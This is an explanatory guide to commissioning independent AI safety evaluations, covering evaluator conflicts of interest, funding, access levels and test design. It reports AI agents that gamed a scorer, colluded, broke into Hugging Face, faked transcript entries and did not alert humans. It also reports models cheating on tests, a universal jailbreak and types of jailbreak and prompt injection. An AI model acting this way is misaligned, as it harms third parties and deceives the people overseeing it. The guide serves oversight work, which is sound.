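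Excluding every former employee would deprive the evaluation of people who know how the company works and where its records are likely to be incomplete. In medicine, two American heart associations compromise by letting experts with relevant company ties join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. In an AI evaluation, a former employee could similarly explain the developer's systems to the team while others write the conclusions.

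Even with a fixed fee, payment can depend on the findings. If a developer hints that a good first phase will lead to a larger second one, the evaluator has much the same incentive as it would with a promised bonus. The contract can address this by settling the second phase at the start or ruling it out.

An evaluator's need for the developer's goodwill is the hardest conflict to remove, because it remains even if the evaluator takes no money. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes experts who worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Hiring several evaluators helps only if they don't all share this weakness. If two evaluators each have an independent 20 per cent chance of softening a serious finding, both will soften it 4 per cent of the time. If both fear losing access to the same developer, the figure could be much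 closer to 20 per cent.

### What AEF-1 asks about independence

AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

Under clause 2.2, the developer under test must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The clause doesn't cover rival developers, so Bak-Coleman argues that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking the rule. The evaluator would still have to disclose any shares the rival held in it. This matters for Goodfire because Anthropic invested in it before OpenAI chose it as an assessor, although nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over the firm.

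Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. More specific questions follow, including one about ownership stakes and one about whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or has an offer to start there next month, can truthfully answer no to the second question.

Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from their father's charity and accepts a job offer from the developer during the test. Bak-Coleman says none of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these conflicts. The general duty to disclose conflicts probably would, if the evaluator took it seriously. But a developer or reader who looked only at the answers to the specific questions could miss all three.

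The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further in some respects. It says that AI developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators (organisations that work inside a developer), which would also rule out control by a rival. These evaluators should have no other "significant commercial business" with developers. The letter doesn't define "significant", so a commissioner would have to set a figure, such as 5 per cent of the evaluator's income. Evaluators should also accept no reward that depends on their findings. The letter asks developers to use several evaluators with different expertise, and calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

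METR's conflict policy starts with a broader question, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The sister's shares and the job offer would both come up under this test. Its weakness is that METR decides what a reasonable outsider would think. AEF-1's narrower questions are easier for someone else to check, so an evaluator could sensibly use both and ask someone outside the organisation to apply METR's test.

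Unlike METR, SecureBio sometimes asks companies to pay for an assessment. It discloses in every public report whether they did. But it doesn't let any AI developer control its work, which closes the gap in clause 2.2.

A developer may also want to check evaluators for conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them on conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. This could keep out someone with shares in a rival, but a developer could also use it to exclude a known critic. Misuse would be easier to notice if the developer published how many people it rejected and the general reasons.

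### Fees, free computing and donations

A direct fee lets a developer buy as much testing as it needs without waiting for a charity or legislature to fund it. It also puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports fair pay for evaluators. If the work were unpaid, only organisations with generous donors could do it. But a direct fee can bias evaluators in favour of the developer paying them, as the Gujarat experiment showed with auditors paid by the firms they audited.

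Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work, although CNBC reports that the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic also wants its embedded evaluators to be financially independent of it. An evaluator can accept a fee and remain independent if the fee is a small part of its income, but this is harder if it needs the fee to pay salaries.

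Developers can also provide evaluators with computing power. OpenAI, for example, is covering the computing costs of Transluce's pilot but is not paying Transluce or its staff. This is fairly harmless when the evaluator uses the computing power only for the test, since someone has to pay to run the model. It is more like a gift when the evaluator also uses it for other work. METR uses the "significant free tokens" it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

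Evaluators could make this easier to judge by publishing the value of what they receive. MATS's *Financial Transparency* does so for a research training programme, listing free access to OpenAI's products that MATS valued at $120,000 in March 2026. Readers can compare that sum with the programme's cash donations, which they couldn't do if the access were described only as "significant".

Donations have grown quickly. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

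*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI audits but doesn't carry them out, wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year. As a rough guide, $71 million would support about 150 people for a year at that rate. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. More donations alone may therefore not produce many more evaluations.

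Donors can have conflicts of interest too. AVERI's donors include a specialist AI insurer, which could benefit if audits became common, and current and former employees of AI companies. Bak-Coleman has mapped links between evaluators, charities and billionaires who invest in AI companies, and argues that passing money through a charity doesn't make it independent. Donors could use these links to influence evaluators, but the map doesn't show that any donor has changed a report. A charity with many donors is also harder for any one of them to pressure.

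Private investors also fund evaluators. Vals AI, a company that builds tests for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Investors will expect the company to find paying customers, who could include the developers it tests.

Government money avoids dependence on developers and donors. Britain's £100 million for its AI taskforce in 2023 was more than METR's recent commitments. METR receives support from the AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But a government that wants to attract AI companies may prefer reassuring results, and a new government can cut the budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence of American federal agencies.

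### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a fund that would choose and pay assessors. Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each.

The Frontier Model Forum would bring the companies together and provide the initial money for a fund, which an independent nonprofit would run. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve methods, and move assessors to another company after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

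The fund would be most useful for preventing a developer from rewarding a friendly assessor with another contract. It would do less to secure access, since a developer could still delay an assessor it disliked or provide a restricted version of the model, unless companies had agreed in advance to admit whomever the fund chose. The plan also relies on an industry body to get started, so developers could influence the rules before the independent nonprofit took over.

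Contributions would be difficult to calculate. A company that builds its own data centres has large capital spending, while one that rents the same computing power may have very little. The first could owe $25 million and the second almost nothing, even if they trained equally dangerous models. It would be fairer to base the charge on total AI spending, including both owned and rented computing power, though outsiders would need access to the companies' accounts to check the figures.

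Companies could also threaten to leave a voluntary fund. If four companies each contributed $25 million and one left after a critical report, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. Companies could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance. Rotating evaluators would be harder to arrange while there are so few of them.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Industry could find it harder to influence these assignments under government oversight than under a private fund. But the proposed fees are opt-in, so a developer could avoid both the fees and the audit by not taking part.

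### FrontierMath

Several of these conflicts arose together in FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for its development. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with less than 2 per cent for earlier models.

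Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 problems as a check.

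When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. There were several innocent explanations for the low score. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model or given it more computing time. OpenAI had also tested on 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. OpenAI said that it had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so it differed slightly from the December model.

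Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If both sets were random samples of equally hard problems, the 15-point difference would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 points. A harder mix of problems could explain some of the gap, and the differences in software, computing time and model could explain more of it. The two scores don't show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that either organisation reported a false number.

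The hidden problems are a better way to detect training on the answers, because a model that had memorised solutions should do much worse on problems whose solutions its developer had never seen. But with only 50 problems, a score of 25 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a small advantage could go unnoticed, though a large amount of cheating would probably show up. Access can also help a developer even if it doesn't cheat, for example if its staff use the kinds of problem in the test to decide what other mathematics to train on.

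Epoch AI has since become more open. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI's payment for developing the benchmark and two further engagements in 2026, one for an audit of the FrontierMath data. Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements about access to data. Before accepting a partner, it considers whether it will keep full editorial control of anything it publishes.

The page still gives no dollar amounts for OpenAI's payments, although it gives them for most large donations. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares as part of a wider portfolio. It discloses these holdings, but a commissioner would have to decide whether they were large enough to matter.

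Hiding the test questions from the developer would solve part of the problem. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a method that prevents Google from seeing an evaluator's prompts. The partners published the method but no score for the model involved, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A 2024 demonstration of a related approach used the older GPT-2 and only five rows of test data, so neither project shows that the technique is ready for a large, confidential test.

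### Evaluators' own reasons for alarm

Evaluators can gain from bad results, just as developers gain from good ones, and both incentives are reasons for caution. A frightening report can attract press coverage, donations and calls for more evaluation. Founders Pledge, which raises money for charities, told donors in 2026 that severe AI risks were "no longer hypothetical". A grantmaker that already believes this may value evidence of danger more than a month of tests that found none.

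Recruitment could have a similar effect, because people who worry about AI are more likely to want this work. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, said in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and thought she could advocate for safety practices more effectively from outside. Her experience may help METR find weaknesses that a more trusting team would miss, but it could also make the team quicker to read an ambiguous result as a warning.

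Evaluators can face pressure towards leniency as well as alarm. METR needs developers' cooperation, and Bak-Coleman is concerned about donors with AI investments. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could overstate a distant danger that interests its donors while avoiding a criticism that would upset the company that gives it access.

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic is some evidence against a simple bias towards alarm. METR made criticisms but also agreed that the risk was very low, whereas an evaluator looking mainly for a frightening conclusion could have stopped at the criticisms. One evaluator's record can't show whether the field as a whole is biased, though.

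An evaluator's report is most likely to become alarmist through its choice and presentation of examples. Suppose a model lies to its user in one of 200 test runs. A report that opens with the lie and leaves out the other 199 runs would be misleading, even if the transcript were genuine. If the report included the full count, readers would see that the model lied in 0.5 per cent of runs, and could then ask how harmful the lie was and whether the test resembled normal use.

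A commissioner can ask the evaluator to write down, before testing, what result would count as reassuring. It can also add a reviewer with different funders who thinks the risk is exaggerated, and let the developer publish a reply alongside the report. A developer's claim that an evaluator is alarmist deserves the same checking as the evaluator's findings, since the developer has an interest in making it.

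## Setting the question and agreeing access

After choosing an evaluator, the commissioner needs to work with them to state a claim that some possible result would prove wrong. No test can answer the question "Is the model safe?", because it leaves open who might be harmed, how people will use the model and how much risk is acceptable.

"The model poses no serious hacking risk" is a bad claim because, if the model broke into a network during testing, the developer could reply that the network was badly defended or that the risk wasn't serious. A better claim would be "With its safeguards off, and given standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each network, the 1 October version can take over fewer than 5 per cent of small company networks."

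The evaluator could test this on 60 networks picked at random from a large collection. If the model took over none of them, the evaluator could accept the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If it took over seven or more, the evaluator could reject the claim with the same confidence. Any number from one to six would leave the question open. With only 20 networks, the model could fail every time and still have a true success rate of almost 14 per cent.

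Claims about a company can be just as specific. A single dated record could refute "staff finished every test in the safety framework before managers approved the release", whereas "the company takes testing seriously" is too vague to refute.

Evaluators should word their conclusions carefully. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a team that spends three weeks testing a system and finds no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion includes the time spent, but a weak team could write the same thing about a dangerous model. Readers also need to know what the team tried and what it would have counted as evidence.

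### What each kind of access allows

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights (the numbers a model learns during training).

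| Access | What it helps an evaluator establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | What it could do without safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work |
| Full written reasoning | Why the model seems to have acted as it did | Whether the reasoning is complete |
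| Weights and internals | Whether the model has abilities that prompts don't bring out | How the company uses the model |
| Training checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared and whether later training changed it | Whether the released version is the same |
| Company records and staff | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whether the records are complete |

An evaluator with access only to the public product can prove that users can get dangerous help by verifying a single case. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the skill or a filter may have blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards helps distinguish these explanations. Brundage and colleagues consider such a version necessary for establishing an upper bound on a model's risk. The evaluator also has to test with the safeguards on, or it will learn little about the product people use.

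Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but some developers show outsiders only a summary. The full text can help an evaluator tell an accident from a deliberate attempt to cheat, though it isn't conclusive, because it may omit something that influenced the action.

Evaluators who have a model's weights can train it further on a task, observe its internal activity as it answers, or alter that activity and see what changes. This may reveal that the model is performing below its ability, or that it behaves well only because it recognises a test. Hurel and colleagues also cite Casper and others, who argue that testers who see only prompts and answers can misidentify the cause of a result.

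Checkpoints let an evaluator find the stage of training at which a behaviour began. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical "signatures" of the tested and released versions to check that they match.

To find out whether managers ignored a warning about a model, an evaluator needs decision logs, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff, because even deep access to the model itself won't show this. Records of how the company used its computing power can also point to a large model that it never mentioned.

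### Time, computing power and stage of development

An evaluator needs enough computing power to make use of its access. Suppose it gives a model 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The whole test uses 2 billion tokens, which takes about 33 hours if the developer allows 1 million tokens per minute. At 100,000 per minute it takes nearly 14 days, longer than the AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's launch. A developer could therefore grant every kind of access in the table and still prevent a proper test by setting a low limit on use.

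The best stage for testing depends on what the commissioner wants to do with the result. Testing early in development leaves time to change the model, but later training may make the findings out of date. Findings from just before release fit the product better, but a bad result could delay a planned launch. After release, evaluators can study how people use the model, though those people are already exposed to its risks. A sensible compromise is to run most of the tests on an early version and repeat the most important ones on the final version.

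Evaluators who see only models intended for release can miss some risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The evaluation agreement should therefore specify whether it covers internal deployment and research models.

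### When an outsider does worse than the developer

An outsider with no interest in the result can still be further from the truth than the developer. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when testers bring out everything it can do. In this invented example, three teams estimate that figure repeatedly:

| Team | Average estimate | Bias | Spread | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
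| Developer that wants a low score | 48% | 12 points too low | 3 points | 12.4 points |
| Outsider with no interest and weak access | 40% | 20 points too low | 8 points | 21.5 points |
| Outsider with no interest and full access | 57% | 3 points too low | 5 points | 5.8 points |

The bias is how far a team's average is from the truth. The spread is the standard deviation of its estimates around that average. Together they give the typical error, or more precisely the root-mean-square error:

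typical error = √(bias² + spread²)

For the developer, this is √(12² + 3²), or about 12.4 points. The outsider with weak access does much worse even though it has no reason to want a low score. If its spread stayed at 8 points, it would do better than the developer only with a bias below about 9.4 points.

Hiring more outsiders with the same weak access would hardly help. If ten of them made independent random errors, averaging their results would cut the spread from 8 points to about 2.5. But the average would still be about 20 points too low, so the typical error would be about 20.2 points. Averaging the developer's 48 per cent with the outsider's 40 per cent would also be a mistake, because the result, 44 per cent, is less accurate than the developer's figure alone. In a test of dangerous skills, it usually makes more sense to start from the higher score and repeat the method that produced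 it, to check whether the score was luck.

Weak access usually lowers a capability score because it gives the model fewer ways to succeed. Testers may get fewer attempts, be unable to train the model further, or have its answers blocked by a filter. None of these limits helps the model solve a task that is beyond it. A team with less time will also find fewer ways around safeguards.

In most safety tests, a developer benefits from an outsider's poor access, even if it didn't mean to, so it has little reason to improve that access. However, outsiders who can't see company records may sometimes raise false alarms, perhaps by reporting a weakness that staff have already fixed.

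### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how confident they can be in an audit's conclusions. An auditor could therefore have a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, with some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
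| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices for several months, with partial access to model internals | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, major training runs and safety decisions over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
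| AAL-4, very high | The whole company continuously, including its hardware, with surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the cost estimates as very uncertain.

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, turn safety filters on and off, and read the model's reasoning. They might find that a model can write working attack software, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policy. They would probably miss capabilities that are hard to bring out and have little chance of catching deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit at all.

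An auditor at AAL-2 checks far more of the company's statements directly. It repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, reads decision records and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. This could reveal that a company had published only its favourable results, but a company determined to hide a whole model might still succeed.

AAL-3 would uncover most of what a company hides, including large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is for people who expect the company to cheat at every opportunity. For example, the United States and China might need AAL-4 to check that each was keeping to an AI safety agreement.

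Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning models no more than about a year behind the best. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, given investment in ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

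A commissioner can use the levels to avoid presenting a few weeks of paid work as proof that a company is honest. But each level combines depth, breadth and time, and real evaluations don't always combine them in the same proportions. An investigator might see very sensitive records for less than a week, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face.

### How METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack

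From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a hidden flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found one another and attacked Hugging Face together.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three researchers report agreeing with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym itself contributed.

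The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI also set the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July. It explained that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, but agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigators could therefore answer their questions well and still leave out much of what the public might want to know.

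They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The original plan was for two days at the company. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, mainly because they kept finding that they hadn't seen enough:

- On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' work and later about 200 more. They received the full record of the agents' main message board late on the last day, and their draft said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.
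- On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they took 15 messages about the attack and could find who had written them in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.
- On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that they now had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

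They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack. This meant they couldn't test, for example, whether the model still tried to cheat when given solvable tasks. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute for this. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked what they could by hand. One agent omitted a large amount of data from a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist.

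Using GPT-5.6 Sol was also awkward because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying but couldn't rule it out. They could have had another company's model repeat some of the analysis, but OpenAI would have had to trust that model with its confidential records.

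The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through Artifactory, an internal store from which they downloaded software. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness can't be used to break into 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs.

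The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit these flags, because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords online. By the following afternoon another was running its own code on the company's servers, and hundreds more had joined in. Most of the agents on the message board stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

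Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to spot.

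They didn't learn until their third visit that the faking had worked, so they would probably have missed it if they had stopped after the planned two days. The number of transcripts they received, and the freedom to ask for more, mattered at least as much as how confidential the material was.

The report's account of what the agents did is fairly strong for the period it covers, because the investigators measured how complete their data was. Its account of why the agents did it is weaker, because it relies more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

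METR had called for much broader investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that these would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that such investigations could take weeks or months. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted companies to give investigators, by law if necessary, the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident.

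### Security and trade secrets

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. The experts worried that someone could copy a model's weights, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, or tamper with it. Evaluators could also leak material by accident, have their passwords stolen, or keep access after their work ended.

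In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model then leaked onto a public file-sharing network. Even people who can only send prompts may be able to copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and prompting a model or seeing its test results as the least dangerous. These ratings are expert judgements, and many of their examples of security failures didn't involve evaluators. The ratings and examples show that the risks are plausible, but not how often an evaluator causes a leak.

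A developer can reduce the risk without shutting evaluators out. It can provide monitored laptops or have the evaluators work on its premises. It can also let them test a model in a sealed computing environment from which they can't copy the weights, and issue passwords that expire automatically. Companies planning a merger often use "clean teams", small groups that see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could give an unfair advantage. An evaluator could do the same by giving a few staff access to training methods and keeping them away from work for rival developers.

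Some security measures make the evaluation worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators log and review testing sessions, but Brundage and colleagues want to stop developers from watching the tests, because developers could use what they learn to prepare for the next one. As a partial solution, the developer could monitor what data leaves the system while a neutral party holds the record of prompts and answers.

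Special hardware may eventually protect both sides by hiding the evaluator's tests from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues say the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

One drawback of working on the developer's premises is that evaluators can lose access to the records when they leave. The Hugging Face investigators wrote much of their report elsewhere, and they couldn't confirm which agent had ordered the search for passwords because they no longer had the transcripts. An access agreement should let evaluators return to check facts while they write.

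Access should match the claim being evaluated. An evaluator checking whether managers followed a release rule needs decision records and interviews, but not the model's weights. An evaluator looking for hidden abilities may need the weights, but not the company's sales plans. Asking only for what the work requires reduces the risk of a leak and makes a refusal harder to justify on security grounds.

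If the developer still refuses, the evaluator can narrow its claim to what it was able to test. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should go further and draw an unfavourable conclusion if the developer has no adequate reason for refusing, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence. They also want an independent mediator to settle disputes about access quickly. Without one, a developer could win the dispute by waiting until the launch.

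## Running the tests

Suppose an evaluator has to find out whether a new model can take over a small company's network, whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using that skill, and whether the model might attack a network it wasn't told to attack. Each question needs its own test, and the evaluator should decide what would count as an answer to each before running any of the tests.

### Deciding what counts as success

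Testers who set the standard after seeing the scores can easily interpret the results to suit themselves, often without noticing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to avoid this by drafting its report before it receives the model. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules, the planned analysis and the kind of headline claim they expect to make, and research directors and outside advisers comment on the draft. The team can only tune the exact prompts once it has the model, but it can agree in advance how to choose them. This practice, which researchers call preregistration, also saves work during a short testing period.

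The evaluator also has to check that the tasks measure the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of questions about dangerous microbes, which may test general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Similarly, a hacking exercise may test skill at puzzles rather than the ability to hack real systems. An expert can often spot these problems by reading the test's design, but usually won't find a bug in the scoring software without running it.

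If the task is to retrieve a hidden flag, success is easy to score. For written answers, experts list what a correct answer must contain, and a second model grades the answers against that list. The evaluator compares some of the second model's grades with the experts' own to see whether they are reliable. Scoring each step of a task also helps. A model that completes eight of the ten steps needed to take over a network is closer to being dangerous than one that fails at the first step, though both would score zero on a pass-or-fail test.

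### Building the test and drawing out the model's ability

To test a model's hacking ability, the evaluator builds a simulated network and connects the model to it through a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. Someone then needs to solve each task by the intended route, because a missing file can make a skilled model fail, and a weak model can pass if it finds an answer left in the wrong folder.

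The next step is elicitation. Testers should tune their prompts and tools on practice tasks that are separate from the scored tasks. Otherwise, their setup may work well only on the tasks they used to tune it.

The amount of computing power can matter as much as the prompts. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59 per cent, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so that score was a lower bound on what the models could do. A low success rate can also be worrying if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs $50 and 2 per cent succeed, a break-in costs $2,500 on average, which a criminal might be willing to pay.

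To interpret a model's score, testers also need to know how well people do on the same tasks. A model that solves 40 per cent of them would be alarming if professionals solved 30 per cent, but less so if beginners solved 90 per cent. The human score depends on who the people are, how long they have, whether they can search the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard.

Evaluators can run an uplift study to find out how much a model helps people with little skill. They give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare the groups' results. These studies need many participants. If 12 of 40 participants succeed with the model and 6 of 40 without it, the success rate has doubled, but the difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 18, so it could be due to chance.

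Few evaluators can do all this for every model. AISI initially planned to start with automated tests that take a few days and run slower ones if the results were worrying or surprising. This is a sensible use of limited time, but if the quick tests miss a dangerous skill, nobody will run the slower test that might have found it.

### Attacking the safeguards

Red teamers first decide what kind of attacker they are imitating, including that person's skill, time and money. They then choose attacks to match, and most fall into a few types:

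- disguising a harmful request so that a filter doesn't recognise it;
- giving the model a false reason to think the request is legitimate;
- spreading the request over a long conversation or splitting it into harmless-looking parts;
- prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model will read, to turn it against its own user;
- automated search, in which software tries many variations and keeps those that work best.

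The most valuable thing an attacker can find is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for many requests. AISI's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that applied the method automatically. A team that had tried only single prompts would have underestimated how useful the jailbreak could be to a determined attacker.

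When a red team gets a model to answer, an expert has to check whether the model's help would actually work. If the developer then fixes the weakness, the red team should try new attacks as well as the old one, because the fix may block only the exact method it reported.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose the red team makes 100 attempts and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and doesn't affect the others, the chance of n failures in a row is

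(1 − p)ⁿ

If a team sees no successes in 100 attempts, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 per cent, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is about 5 per cent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A success rate below 3 per cent may still be far too high. If a flaw works in 0.3 per cent of attempts, a test of 100 attempts will miss it about 74 per cent of the time. But someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and software can make that many overnight. The red team would need about 1,000 attempts to have the same chance of finding the flaw first.

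The calculated upper limit is too low if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose the team tries ten prompts ten times each, and the model responds to each prompt the same way every time. The 100 attempts then provide only as much information as ten, and the upper limit rises from 3 per cent to about 26 per cent. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. And the limit applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

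Runs can also affect one another directly. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An evaluator who wants independent runs has to reset everything an agent can change, which is impossible if the agent can reach the open internet.

### How one scoring choice changed a result

Models sometimes pass tests by cheating, and evaluators can usually discover this only by reading transcripts, which record what a model did and often its reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those that came from cheating.

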